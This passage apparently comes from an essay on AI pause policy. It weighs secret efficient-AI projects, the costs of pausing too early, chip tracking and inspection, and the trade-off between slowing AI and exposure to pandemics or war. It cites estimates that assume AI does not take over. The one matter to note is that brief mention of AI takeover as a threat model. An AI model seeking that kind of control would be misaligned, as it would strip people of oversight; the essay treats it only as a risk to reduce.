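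A secret project might not need many chips, though, if it found a much more efficient way to build AI. One critic in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* asks about a rush to develop a design modelled on the brain. The reply is that sudden advances that need far less computing power than the leading systems use have been rare, and that a slowdown gives no obvious reason to expect more of them. This suggests that the risk in any single year is low, but it accumulates over a long pause. If the chance of such a discovery were 2% a year, it would reach 18% over a decade.

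### Pausing too early

A pause that comes too early can also lead people to refuse a later one that would do more good, because they may decide the first was pointless if nothing bad happened during it. Bostrom adds that people who call for a pause and don't get one may lose credibility if no disaster follows, even if they were right about the risk.

These are reasons to save the slowdown for the period around AGI. But nobody will know exactly when that period has begun, and an agreement between rival governments could take years to negotiate. Countries that wanted to stop at the right moment would need to have inspectors, ways to track chips and the legal power to limit training in place well beforehand. These measures could make a later pause possible without delaying AI by much.

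Waiting also leaves people exposed for longer to other dangers, such as engineered pandemics and war between great powers. Two researchers at Forethought guessed at the chance of avoiding such catastrophes over the next century, assuming that AI doesn't take over and no tiny group seizes control of the world. If AI research is fully automated by 2027, one put the chance at 97% and the other at 98.5%. If that happens by 2045, their guesses fall to 95% and 95.5%, so the 18 extra years lower the chance by two or three percentage points. If each extra year cut the risk of takeover by as much as Kokotajlo's figures suggest, one year would offset that. The race simulation already accounts for other disasters, and it shows a gain of just under two points over the same 18 years.
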